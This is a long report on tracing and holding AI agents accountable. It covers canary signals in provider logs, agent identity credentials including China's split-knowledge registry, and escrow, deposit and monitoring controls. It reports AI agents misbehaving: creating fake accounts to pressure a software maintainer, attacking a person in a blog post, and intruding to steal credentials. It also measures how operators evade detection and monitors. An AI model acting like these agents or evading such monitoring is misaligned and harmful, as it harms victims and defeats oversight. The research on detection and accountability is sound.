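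One agent can also pose as several people. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent made false accounts to pressure the maintainer of a software project. This is a small Sybil attack, which relies on complaints from several people being harder to dismiss than complaints from one. The maintainer had only the accounts to go on and could not trace them to the agent, but the institute could because it was running the agent.

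### Putting a signal where the agent will read it

In the Hugging Face case, the stolen credentials appeared in both companies' evidence and served as an accidental marker. Chocron and colleagues propose creating such a marker on purpose. They call it a canary, the security term for planted material that reveals who has accessed it.

Their protocol needs an authority between the victim and the model provider. This could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or another organisation with the right to make requests. Suppose the dishonest seller in the wallet case had defrauded thousands of buyers and was still taking orders. The authority would proceed as follows:

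1. It places an order that includes a made-up reference code, and notes when the seller's agent reads it.
2. It sends the code and a narrow time window to each participating model provider, since it doesn't know which one the agent uses.
3. Each provider searches the requests that its models received during that window. If the agent passed the order to a hosted model, the code is in that provider's logs, next to the account that sent it.
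4. The provider investigates the matching account. It can warn the customer or suspend the account, or give the result to the authority for a legal process.

The authority never searches the logs itself. Ordinary users do not have to register their agents in advance or identify them to the people they deal with. The work a search takes depends on how many sessions were active in the time window, not on how many the provider has stored.

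Some agents don't accept messages, so the authority has to predict where the agent will go next and put the signal there beforehand. For example, it might notice that the agent is working through a company's employees one by one. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the signal and the search finds nothing.

The signal can also be something the agent has already read, if it was distinctive enough. For example, after an attack, a victim could ask providers to search for the unusual name of a file the agent opened. This would have suited Hugging Face's case, because the company had stopped its intruder before it knew which provider to ask.

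### Codes and combinations

An exact code works when the operator isn't trying to hide. In tests, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had put into conversations and into the pages of simulated hacking challenges. The method was less reliable with ordinary web agents, because some summarise a page before passing it to the model and lose the code. The best-placed visible codes still reached the model more than 60% of the time.

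For operators who try to hide, the signal is a combination of ordinary features. These might include a topic, a mood and a habit of speech in a conversation, or the layout and style of a web page. The authority secretly picks a few features from a long list and writes material that has all of them. The provider then runs a small classifier over every session in the window to estimate which features are present. A session matches if it contains at least a set number of the chosen features.

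Many conversations are angry, but far fewer combine anger with four other chosen features. Chocron and colleagues used 30 features for conversations, from which an authority can choose five in 142,506 ways. The agent also needs these features to do its job, so an operator who interferes with them risks making the agent perform worse.

The researchers tested this in three settings:

- **Conversations.** They generated 200,000 synthetic chats between a person and an assistant, and used about 180,000 of them to measure false matches.
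- **Web pages.** They put signals into 10,000 real pages and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones.
- **Hacking challenges.** An agent tried to solve 15 security exercises in an isolated environment. They measured false matches on 150 unmarked sessions.

The table gives the results when the signal had five features. A match required three of those features in conversations and four in the other two settings.

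| | Conversations | Web pages | Hacking challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected, operator not evading | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Detected, operator evading without knowing the possible features | 83.1% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| Detected, operator evading with the full list of features | 19.2% | 93.9% | 71.4% |
| Unmarked sessions that matched by mistake | 1.5% | 10.6% | 3.6% |

Tracing is least reliable in conversations, because a short message contains each feature in only one or two places. This matters because scams and harassment happen largely in conversation. A longer signal of nine features helped. The provider still found 84.7% of the conversations of an operator who knew the full list, and the evasion removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages the agent received.

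Evasion also reduced the share of hacking challenges that the agent solved, from 39% to 17% in one further set of runs and from 31% to 9% in another. The agent had solved 46% when the pages carried no signal, so the signal by itself also lowered the share somewhat.

Chocron and colleagues found that an operator who knew everything about the system except which features the authority had chosen could escape a match, but only by giving up much of the agent's ordinary activity. At strict settings, the agent had to give up 84% of unmarked conversations, 46% of unmarked web pages and 43% of unmarked hacking sessions. A scammer who had to ignore five out of six potential victims would lose most of the business, though a spy interested in a single target might accept the loss.

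These figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. In two of the settings, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions, and none of the tests used a real provider's logs.

### How many innocent accounts match

The provider checks every session in the window, so with a false-match rate of 1.5%, 10,000 active sessions would produce about 150 false matches alongside the session the authority wanted. At the rate for web pages, there would be more than 1,000. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a ranked list of candidates for staff to review, not as an identification.

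Stricter settings shorten the list of matches but miss more culprits. When six of nine features had to match, 0.2% of unmarked conversations matched by mistake, but the provider found only 79% of the marked ones.

Repeating the test with a new signal should help more. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, only two or three of the 150 innocent sessions in the first example would match again, while the right session would have about a 93% chance of matching both times. But the errors may not be independent, because some customers' agents will regularly handle similar material. A repeat also requires the agent to still be active and reading, as the one in Shambaugh's case was for six days.

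### Agents and people that tracing cannot reach

The protocol works only with hosted models. An operator who runs a model on private hardware leaves no record with any provider, and models that can be run this way are already good enough for demanding work. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, for its own forensic analysis after the safeguards on commercial models blocked the company's requests as if they came from an attacker.

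Serious offenders often use hosted models because these are more capable and easier to set up than private ones. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code in a spying campaign against about 30 targets, and a lone operator who used Claude Code and an OpenAI model to break into several Mexican government bodies. Tracing may drive some of these people to private models, but that would leave them with less capable models for as long as hosted ones stay ahead.

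The provider must also have kept its logs and be willing to search them honestly. The protocol would still work despite the matplotlib operator's habit of switching providers, as long as every provider took part, because the signal would appear in the logs of whichever one the agent was using then. The protocol would fail if that provider had already deleted the records or was in a country that ignored the request.

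Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider is not the wrongdoer. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both provider and operator, and the agents were running in internal tests rather than on a customer's account, so a search limited to customer accounts would have found nothing. If providers' own experiments can harm outsiders, the search must cover them too, and an outside auditor may need to confirm that it does.

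Even a correct match identifies only an account. The provider can suspend the account, which stops the agent until its operator opens another. But a victim who wants compensation needs a real name behind the account, and customer checks do not always provide one. If an agent has no responsible owner, tracing it cannot identify anyone to sue.

Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, payments and court orders, but they expect incidents to become too numerous for this approach. Their protocol would help most in cases like Shambaugh's, where the harm is real but no police force would spend months investigating it.

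### Safeguards against misuse

The same method could unmask people who have done nothing wrong. A government could put a distinctive phrase on a dissident website and ask providers which customers' agents had read it. A company could do the same to find out which journalist or competitor was studying its prices. Every match in these cases would be correct, so lowering the method's error rate would not protect the people it identified.

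Chocron and colleagues propose several safeguards as design principles, which their experiments did not test. Providers would accept requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate reason, limit how many requests each party could make, and keep a record for auditors. Staff would review a match through the provider's abuse or legal procedures before acting on it. The authority would see nothing from unrelated sessions.

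Much depends on who is authorised to ask a provider about its customers. Chocron and colleagues would include platforms' abuse teams and infrastructure companies as well as the police. The companies can respond faster than a court, but they have commercial interests, and some compete with the customers they would be asking about. One solution is to let them request a warning or a suspension, but to release names only when a court has approved it. A provider that had verified its customers would then be operating a form of identity escrow.

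The provider has to keep a request secret from the operator, who could otherwise stop the agent or change its behaviour before the search. The signal must also stay secret, or someone could feed it to an innocent person's agent to frame them. But customers who don't know about a search cannot challenge it. Providers could notify them after the investigation, as long as the authority could not postpone that notice forever.

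How certain a match must be depends on what the provider will do with it. Sending a warning to 20 accounts when only one of them is responsible does little harm. Giving the police 20 names would expose 19 innocent customers to investigation, so a provider should repeat the test with a fresh signal before it discloses anyone's identity.

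## Identifiers and credentials that lead back to a principal

A model provider's logs lead at best to an account, and only after an agent has done harm. Several research groups propose instead that agents present a credential before anyone deals with them. A credential is a digitally signed statement that the recipient can check, for example that a verified person is responsible for the agent. In the wallet case, the buyer's software would ask the seller's agent for one before sending the $300. The protection this gives depends on who issued the credential, what it links, and who can follow the link back to the principal.

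### An ID for each session

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed IDs for individual instances of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one user's chat session. Two sessions with the same model can behave differently because of the user's instructions, a malfunction or a hijacking, so an ID for the whole model would not help an investigator tell them apart.

The company that runs the system for its users, called the deployer, would usually issue the ID. The ID consists of an identifier, which refers to that one instance, and attributes, which can include safety test results, past incidents or which instance created this one. If someone told an instance to run an influence campaign and it created many others, each aimed at a different person, investigators could use that last attribute to trace them back to the original.

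In the wallet case, the seller's agent would send its ID along with its price. The buyer's software could see which company and model were behind the agent and whether anyone had reported incidents. It would probably not see the operator's name, because Chan and colleagues think a user's verified identity may be suitable only for government authorities. The deployer could still look up the account and stop the instance.

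The seller could also escape a bad history by starting a new session, which creates a new instance with a clean ID. Chan and colleagues allow for incident records about an instance, a user or a whole system, but only a record about the user would follow a dishonest seller from one session to the next.

They also consider three attacks. Someone might alter an ID on its way to the buyer, forge one in the deployer's name, or attach a real one to a different agent. Encrypted connections deal with the first and digital signatures with the second. For the third, they point to existing standards that tie information about origin to a piece of content. These defenses all assume an honest issuer, but a seller who runs an agent on private hardware would have to write the agent's ID and could put anything in it.

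Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, in which a payment service might slow down agents without IDs but should still let them in. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping group, added the link to a principal that had been missing. It describes identity binding, which ties an agent or its actions to a person or organisation that already has a legal identity.

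### Signing what the agent may do

Knowing who the principal is doesn't establish what they authorised. The anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post claimed never to have ordered the post, and Shambaugh had no way to check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) addresses this problem by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another or give an app access to their calendar.

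The design uses three tokens, which are small signed files. One comes from an identity provider, such as the company that runs the user's email, and confirms the user's identity. Another describes the agent. The third, the delegation token, refers to the other two and specifies what the user allows the agent to do and for how long.

The buyer in the wallet case might use a delegation token to let a purchasing agent spend up to $300 on data analysis. A seller or payment company that checked the token would refuse an order for $3,000. The seller's token would show that a particular account holder had authorised the selling agent to take orders. The identity provider could identify that person, and the token would stop working when it expired or the user cancelled it.

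This makes it harder for a principal to disown an agent, but permission to sell data analysis doesn't guarantee that the agent will deliver it. The identity provider may also have checked only an email address. A thief who copies an agent's tokens and keys can act with the victim's authority and leave a signed trail that leads to the victim. Short expiry times limit the damage but don't prevent it.

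An operator can also keep the credential and change the agent behind it. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, therefore combine time-limited delegation from a human with checks on the agent's configuration. They reject a central registrar, arguing that agents can be copied and retired at machine speed, across platforms that don't trust each other. Each agent instead creates its own identifier from a cryptographic key. But anyone can create these identifiers with almost no effort, and Ramil and colleagues assume an attacker will. The identifiers therefore cannot limit how many agents one party runs, so any limit has to come from the humans who delegate.

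### A different pseudonym for each relationship

If an agent showed the same credential to everyone, the businesses it dealt with could compare records and build a profile of its principal. The August 2026 workshop proposal by Hadfield and colleagues avoids this with pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, which give the agent a different pseudonym for each relationship. The principal registers the agent with a third-party registry, which keeps the link between the pseudonyms and the principal. Hadfield and colleagues compare such an identifier to a licence plate, which means little to other drivers but which an authority can look up.

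The agent can also register a profile. Hadfield and colleagues would include a "bill of materials" that lists the agent's models, the tests they have been through and the company that provides the agent. The profile would also record the principal, what the agent may do and who approved it, and perhaps the agent's goals.

Buyers would choose how much to check. For a 24-cent purchase, the buyer's software might skip the identity check. For the 300-dollar order, it might confirm that the seller has a registered identifier, and for a large transfer it might also request the part of the registry profile that shows authorisation. A seller without an identifier could still trade with anyone who didn't ask for one, so the scheme would constrain fraudsters only where buyers or platforms required one. But it needs no new law or government body, and companies could start using it with existing protocols.

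After a fraud, the buyer would ask the registry to trace the pseudonym. The proposal is somewhat unclear about how easy this should be. Hadfield and colleagues write that counterparties could send the registry requests "as necessary", but also suggest that a neutral third party could hold sensitive data and disclose it only through due process after an agent had caused harm. The difference matters to honest principals because a competitor could invent a complaint to learn their names. The proposal also doesn't explain how the registry would cancel an identifier.

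Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that a central registry could expose sensitive information. In 2011, thieves stole the details of 35 million South Koreans in a single breach. An agent registry would hold names and also a record of which businesses each principal's agents dealt with.

Separate pseudonyms also weaken reputation. If a dishonest seller appears under a different pseudonym to each buyer, the second buyer can't tell that the first victim's warning applies. The registry would have to add proven complaints to the agent's profile, or answer questions such as "has this principal's agent defrauded anyone?" without giving the name. A single pseudonym for everyone on one marketplace, like Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime pseudonyms, would preserve reputation there but let buyers and sellers combine what they know about an agent.

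Copying also makes agents harder to identify. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that work for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds as well as one that lasts 20 years, and that record which agents descend from which, but they do not describe a method. If each of a thousand short-lived copies needs its own entry, the registry must handle a vast number of registrations, but if they share one, investigators may be unable to tell which copy acted.

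### Two agencies with half the link each

China's split-knowledge system, which He and colleagues describe, is a form of identity escrow meant to keep any one registry from holding all the information. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, holds principals' names. The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under the national planning agency, holds the list of agents. A reference number that only these two agencies have links the names to the agents.

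If the seller in the wallet case were an individual in China who had joined the system, the sale would work as follows:

1. The seller opens SIC's app, which redirects to the ministry's identity service for a face scan and other checks. The service returns a reference number to SIC but no name. The ministry would give any other organisation a different number for the same person.
2. SIC issues the seller a digital identifier. The seller installs SIC's connector on the computer where the agent runs and registers the agent's public key. SIC then issues a credential that links the key to the identifier.
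3. When the agent takes the order, it presents a new proof that a verified principal stands behind it. The buyer's service checks the proof and keeps a copy, but cannot see who the principal is.
4. If the seller doesn't deliver and a legal authority takes up the case, the authority orders SIC to hand over the reference number for that agent. It then orders the ministry to match the number to a name.

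A different agency, which manages business registrations, checks the identity of companies. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) gives each agent a public address that looks like an email address.

The ministry's part of the arrangement already exists. TechNode's *China rolls out national online ID card platform* (2025) reports that the identity service moved from a pilot to large-scale use in July 2025, when its app had more than 16 million downloads.

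The division protects principals well against businesses and hackers. A marketplace has no names to sell or lose. A hacker who broke into only one of the two databases couldn't match names to agents, because the ministry's holds the names and SIC's holds the agents.

It does not protect them against the Chinese state, which can order both agencies to cooperate, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The barrier consists of rules and procedures, so nothing technical would stop an improper official request. Each agency can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to review a whole trace, and nobody has to tell the person concerned. SIC can also see which agents belong to the same person, so it could build a profile of everything those agents do and would need only one more disclosure to identify that person.

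A cryptographic threshold scheme would divide the power to reveal a name among several parties, for example five, at least three of whom would have to cooperate. He and his colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better. They didn't adopt it because the ministry's service already returned anonymous reference numbers, and switching would have meant rebuilding the national service. They add that the government would probably appoint the parties anyway.

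For He and colleagues, escrow suits principals who have more to fear from businesses than from the state. Where the state is the greater threat, they prefer credentials that people keep themselves, as in the European Union's digital identity wallet, even though a holder can then refuse to disclose anything. If the courts don't effectively restrain the tracing authority, their advice is "do not deploy escrow here". They decline to judge whether China's courts provide that restraint. Three of the four work for SIC, CNNIC or the business-registration agency, and the fourth for a technology company, so they were not well placed to judge.

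### Copies, stolen keys and bans

In the Chinese system, a registered agent can share its connector and key with the agents it creates. The principal does not have to register each one, but their signatures are identical. A trace therefore leads to the principal and the group but cannot show which member acted.

The system makes it hard to register an agent in someone else's name without their involvement. The principal is then responsible for protecting the key, and He and colleagues exclude stolen keys and compromised computers from their analysis. A thief with the seller's key could accept orders that lead back to the seller, who would then have to prove the theft. Straw owners are also a problem because the ministry checks each person only once. Someone paid to pass the face scan can then register any number of agents for whoever is paying.

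He and colleagues also admit that hiding principals from businesses weakens other safeguards. If a marketplace bans an agent, the same person can register another, and the marketplace can't tell that the two are connected. Reputation therefore can't build up across a principal's agents.

Only SIC can cut off all of a person's agents at once, and it may do so at the formal request of authorised government agencies. The block takes effect the next time a service checks the credential. The system's designers have not settled which agencies may request a block, whether it cancels existing credentials or only prevents new ones, or how a blocked person can appeal. These open questions matter as much as the rules on tracing, because a mistaken block could shut down an honest business that relies on its agents.

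Some information leaks out of the system no matter how careful the agencies are. An agent's public address is the same everywhere, so services can pool their records of what it did. If an agent books appointments for one household, its activity will soon reveal whose agent it is.

### The case for attribution

He and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think harmed parties need a defendant. They distinguish four conceptions of accountability, based on transparency (operators or the public watch what agents do), reputation, prevention (harmful actions are blocked before they occur), and attribution. They define attribution as a reliable path, available only through due process, from a harmful action to a definite legal principal.

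They argue that the first three are useful but only attribution can give a harmed party a legal remedy. They limit this claim to actions with legal consequences, such as fraud and breach of contract.

Damages usually require an identified party, since a court can't order an unknown party to pay. Other remedies are possible without one, such as a refund from a contract that holds the buyer's payment, or the order to take down Ooki DAO's website. Identifying the responsible party also doesn't guarantee a remedy, as the Bybit case shows.

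He and colleagues also argue that tracing is unavoidable because no major jurisdiction permits fully anonymous, untraceable financial activity at scale. This claim is too strong, since even the European Union's strict rules on crypto transfers don't cover payments between two wallets that no firm manages.

Under their design, a cheated buyer cannot look up the seller and has to persuade an authority to start a trace. He and his colleagues defend this restriction because any route open to victims would also help prying or colluding businesses learn the names that the system is designed to keep from them. But few police forces would send orders to two national agencies over a 300-dollar loss. The stored record shows that the seller's agent took the order, but a failure to deliver leaves no signed record, so the buyer would also need ordinary evidence of it. The system is therefore more useful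 against a seller who has defrauded thousands of people, since one trace would serve all of them.

### Whether the Chinese system is running

He and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the system was in internal testing and would open to the public in the third quarter. By early December there seemed to be no public report, in English or Chinese, that it had opened, and no published measurements of its performance. Outsiders cannot test it independently. The team had promised to report how many agents joined, what misuse occurred and how often authorities traced someone, though they warned that some of these figures might remain secret. They also promised not to treat a low number of traces as a success, because it could just mean that few people were using the system.

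Other Chinese identity systems for agents started in these months and are easy to confuse with this one. In October, CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud launched a platform that ties agents to internet domain names, according to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026). The platform checks two certificates for each agent and keeps a registration log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, began trials of a separate network that registers agents and verifies their identities. 新华网's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) reports that the academy opened a centre in Xiamen in September, after one in Beijing. By October it was inviting companies, universities and developers to apply, according to 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. None of these reports mentions a link split between two agencies.

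In November, China's internet regulator and ten other bodies issued rules for a national digital identity system, covering people, organisations and industrial equipment. The text, in 京报网's *全文｜分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定* (2026), encourages using these identities for agents. Registration is voluntary, and the police ministry verifies individuals. Companies providing the service may not use records of identity checks for profiling or marketing, and need consent before linking a person's identifier to their other accounts.

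A voluntary credential can become hard to refuse. He et al. note that the pressure to join their system will grow as more services require it. People who can't pass the identity check, or who have reason to avoid the police, would then lose access to those services even though no law excluded them.

### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to limit how many accounts a person can have without letting anyone trace the holder. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential, which produces a separate pseudonym for each website the person signs up to. The website learns that a real person is behind the account and has no other account there based on the same credential. It doesn't learn who the person is, and the issuer can't find out where the person has used the credential.

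As Chan and colleagues point out, proof of personhood shows that someone is a unique human without revealing who they are, and it does not identify AI systems. A marketplace could still require it from every seller and list all of a seller's agents under the same pseudonym. After the 300-dollar fraud, it could ban the pseudonym, and the seller could not return with a new agent. The pseudonym would not reveal whom to sue, whereas the Chinese system can supply a defendant but leaves the marketplace unable to recognise a repeat offender.

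The buyer would not get the money back, because nobody could name the seller. The ban would also fail if the seller bought or borrowed another person's credential, or if the marketplace accepted several issuers and the seller had a credential from each. A company that runs agents is not a human being, so it would need a different kind of credential or an employee willing to lend one. People whom no issuer serves would be shut out.

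| Design | Who issues it | What it links | What the buyer sees | Who can reveal the principal | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance ID | The deployer | One session and facts about it | Deployer, model, past incidents | The deployer, if it knows the user | The deployer stops the instance |
| Authenticated delegation | An identity provider and the user | User, agent and permitted tasks | The permissions and some details of the user | The identity provider | Expiry or cancellation |
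| Pseudonym for each relationship | A registry | Agent and principal | A pseudonym and any profile data the agent shares | The registry or an escrow holder | Not specified |
| Split-knowledge binding | SIC, after the police ministry's check | The agent's key and a person's identifier | Proof that a verified principal exists | An authority that compels both agencies | SIC blocks it at a government agency's request |
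| Personhood credential | A body that limits each person to one | A person and a pseudonym on one site | That a unique person holds the account | Nobody | The site bans the pseudonym |

### Which standards exist

Most of these designs use components that standards bodies have already adopted. OAuth 2.0 comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, and OpenID Connect from the OpenID Foundation, an industry group. The Chinese system uses a format for signed credentials standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium. These standards specify how to sign and check a claim, but not what an agent's credential must contain or who may trace it.

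China has gone furthest towards standards specifically for agents. Its seven documents offer non-binding guidance on identity codes, identity management, and how agents find each other, cooperate and use tools (Cao, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, June 2026). By late July, more than 2,000 agents had received identity codes, according to 每经网's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

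Zheng, Liu and colleagues submitted *Agent Identity Managenment* to the IETF as a draft in November 2025. Anyone can submit a draft, so it had no formal standing, and it expired six months later without adoption by any IETF group. The OpenID Foundation published a white paper on identity for AI agents in October 2025, and the US standards agency, NIST, followed with a concept paper in February 2026. White papers and concept papers describe problems and invite comment, so they contain no requirements for companies to comply with.

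Even a common format would not make one country's credentials useful in another. A German buyer's software might be able to verify the signature on a Chinese agent's credential, but only a Chinese authority could order the two agencies to reveal the principal. As far as He and colleagues know, no countries have agreed to recognise each other's agent identities. They predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that trade between agents will divide along that line.

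## Controls that work without a named principal

The strongest case for observability without legal identity is that victims often don't need a defendant. This matters when, for example, one country refuses another's tracing request and the victim has nobody to sue. If a control blocks a harmful act, or immediately compensates the victim from money already set aside, nobody has to find the operator later. Such controls don't depend on identity documents, which a straw owner can supply, or on a principal who is solvent and within reach of a court. They can also cover a $300 loss that nobody would sue over, and they let honest operators keep their names private.

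Four mechanisms could do this. In each of them, somebody still has to judge the agent, and may judge wrongly.

| Mechanism | Who judges | What they must be able to see | What happens if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow that pays on delivery | An evaluator, or a program that tests the work | The agreed task and the delivered result | The seller gets paid for bad work, or does good work for nothing |
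| Forfeited deposit | A verifier, an arbitrator or anyone who challenges a claim | A rule fixed in advance and a reliable record of the act | An honest operator loses money, or a victim gets none |
| Configuration proof | Whoever approved the configuration, then software that checks the proof | A fingerprint of the model, instructions, tools and memory | A harmful agent keeps its approval, or a harmless update costs an honest agent its approval |
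| Live monitoring | The company that runs the agent or supplies its tools | The agent's actions as they happen | Harm gets through, or an honest agent stops in the middle of a job |

The 2026 survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* notes that most work on blockchain-based controls for agents still consists of local protocols, proposals and single prototypes. The evidence for these controls therefore comes mostly from tests.

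### Escrow and its evaluator

ERC-8183 is a draft Ethereum standard for escrow, proposed in February 2026. In the wallet case, the buyer would lock the $300 in a contract, the seller would submit the analysis, and an evaluator chosen by the buyer would approve or reject it. Approval releases the money to the seller. The buyer gets it back if the evaluator rejects the analysis or doesn't answer by the deadline.

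Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran this contract on a local test blockchain. The task was to compute a document's digital fingerprint, which a program can check exactly. When the contract accepted whatever the evaluator decided, it paid for all 12 wrong answers and only 8 of 16 correct ones. Requiring the evaluator to use a checking program stopped the 12 bad payments, but the contract still paid for only 8 correct answers. It paid for all 16 once sellers could run the check themselves. The researchers staged these cases to expose failures, so the figures don't show how often real evaluators err.

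No program can check most data analysis this way. Sun and colleagues therefore had language models judge 120 answers that people had already rated, 72 of them below the pass mark. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, approved 19 of those 72 and failed to approve 19 of the 48 good answers. Qwen3.6 Plus, a larger model, approved 16 bad answers and failed to approve 25 good ones. Adding more judges didn't reliably help. When two models had to agree, they passed 17 bad answers, and adding a third with a majority vote raised this to 34.

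Judges built on similar models also tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are equivalent to fewer than two independent judges.

A crooked seller could also bribe the evaluator. ERC-8183 doesn't require evaluators to post a deposit, so a corrupt one risks losing only future work, and an evaluator with a new name has little to lose. This moves the problem of disposable identities from the seller to the evaluator. Sun and colleagues calculate that evaluators' deposits, like a seller's stake, must grow as the chance of a penalty falls, though each can be smaller if several evaluators have to approve. But where quality is a matter of opinion, nobody may be able to prove that an approval was false. The chance of a penalty is then close to zero, and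 no deposit is large enough to deter bribery.

### Deposits that misconduct forfeits

Ethereum runs the best-established deposit scheme. Its validators, who propose and vote on blocks, lock up money as a deposit. If one signs two different blocks for the same turn, the network expels it and destroys part of its deposit. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) explains that such rules almost never penalise an honest validator, because the two signatures prove the offence. The network can impose the penalty without knowing who runs the validator. Few kinds of misconduct by AI agents leave such clear proof.

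In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the idea to agents. The provider, which builds and operates the agent, registers specific promises, such as emailing only people on a list, and locks up money to back each one. Software records every tool the agent uses. A user who believes a promise was broken files a claim with a small bond, and an independent verifier checks the record against the promised rule. The user receives a fixed payout if the rule was broken and otherwise loses the bond to the provider. A provider that doesn't produce a matching record within three days loses automatically, so it can't avoid the payout by deleting the evidence.

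The team put the system on Base, a public blockchain, and ran 16 trial claims. They measured its accuracy separately, on recorded runs from three standard agent tests. It caught a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one and raised a false alarm in 6.7% of the rest. When they changed two of the tests so that agents recorded things like user consent in a fixed format, the detection rate rose to 79.8% and the false alarm rate to 7.4%.

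The averages combine tasks with very different results. The system caught more than 90% of successful attacks in one test, where it could look for known actions such as sending a particular link. In customer-service tasks, it caught 18% of bad runs when it used ordinary records and 60% when it used better ones. In one false alarm, a user had asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife, whose address was in his message but not on the approved list. In a live system, that mistake could cost an honest provider its money.

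Hua and colleagues assume that the provider installs the recording software honestly. The design can therefore handle a careless company or a misbehaving agent, but not a provider that plans to cheat from the start. Such a provider could also pose as a user, provoke violations and claim the whole deposit before real victims do. Hua and colleagues reply that this would work only once, because everyone would see the empty deposit and the provider would lose its reputation. But that loss matters little if the provider can return under another name.

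*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes Recourse, a system that repairs damage before paying for it. If an agent deletes too much of a database, Recourse restores a backup and then pays for what is still missing. In a simulation, it roughly halved uncompensated harm compared with permission checks and local repair alone. In one set of runs, the unpaid loss fell from 5,000 to 2,470 units, and slightly more than half of that drop came from refusing to run some risky actions rather than from payouts. An ordinary escrow run by one company, with the same payment rules, did equally well. The blockchain's advantage is that the company can't refuse to pay, which matters only if customers don't trust the company.

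Recourse accepts a claim unless someone disputes it within a set period. A challenger posts a bond, wins the claimant's equal bond if right, and loses their own if wrong. If the bonds are $100 and checking the claim costs $20, challenging is worthwhile only for someone at least 60% sure that the claim is false. With bonds of $10, it is never worthwhile. When nobody challenged inflated claims in the simulation, losses were about five times as high. Small claims, which are the easiest to settle without a court, are therefore the ones people are least likely to check.

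### Constraints in place of reputation

Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make Sybil attacks too expensive, but say this replaces reputation with economic regulation. They propose constraining agents before they act, with the aim of making reputation unnecessary. A cryptographic link would tie an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. Software would compare the agent's actions with its declared limits in real time, and the system would automatically restrict, isolate or shut down the agent if it exceeds them.

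They aim these constraints at the operator or the protocol, because they don't expect an agent to regulate itself. They therefore argue for observability because it lets someone intervene, not because logs alone deter misconduct.

Sun and colleagues describe two ways to prove what an agent is running. Special hardware can measure the software it has loaded and sign the result, but the buyer has to trust the chip's maker. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular computation was run, without revealing its private contents, but it can take a lot of computation to produce. Either method could reveal that a seller had swapped a strong model for a cheap one, but neither shows that the work is good unless the proof covers the agreed test of quality.

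Deciding what counts as a change is also hard. If the proof covers memory, an agent that learns from each customer needs a new evaluation after every job, but if the proof leaves memory out, an attacker can plant false memories and the agent still passes. Hu and colleagues call this an open question. Earlier in the same paper, they write that tracking every change, including changes to the text the model is working from, is not realistically achievable. Partial proofs could still catch the easiest form of deception, which is replacing the model behind a trusted name.

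### Monitoring and logs

Alan Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents* summarises a longer paper by Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), which explains how monitoring could work when a company runs agents for its users. The company could enforce clear rules, such as spending limits or a ban on sending out sensitive data, and pause a large payment until the user confirms it, as banks do. It could also look for patterns across many agents, such as prices moving together in a way that suggests collusion. If the company stopped an agent, the user could ask for a human to review the decision.

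A company can monitor for abuse without keeping logs. Some cloud providers did this after promising business customers that they would store none. This protects trade secrets but leaves little to search if harm comes to light months later. For example, an agent that screens job applicants may discriminate in ways that only appear across hundreds of decisions. Chan, Ezell and colleagues would therefore keep more detailed logs for riskier work and limit who can read them. Many uses of the logs need only totals or records without names.

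Hua and colleagues' system also guards against an operator who rewrites the log. The recording software computes a fingerprint of the record after every action and sends the user a signed copy. If the operator later alters an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Recording a session on the blockchain cost less than one cent.

*Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a more general version. An operator would register each record's fingerprint with an outside service, so that someone who trusts neither the operator nor the agent could check that the record existed and hasn't changed. The IETF published an architecture for such services in June 2026, but the draft has no formal standing, and three of its four main parts are still blank. The finished part describes how to prove which named person authorised an action, so even this scheme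 relies on a named person for some purposes. It also has no remedy for an operator who refuses to record anything, and a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the original entry was true.

### An $800 loss and a $2 million loss

Bindschaedler and colleagues give sample terms for an agent that edits a database, including a payout of up to $1,000 per failure, backed by a $10,000 deposit. Suppose the agent deletes too many rows and a backup restores most of them, leaving $800 in damage. The deposit covers the full $800, and the customer never needs to know who the operator is.

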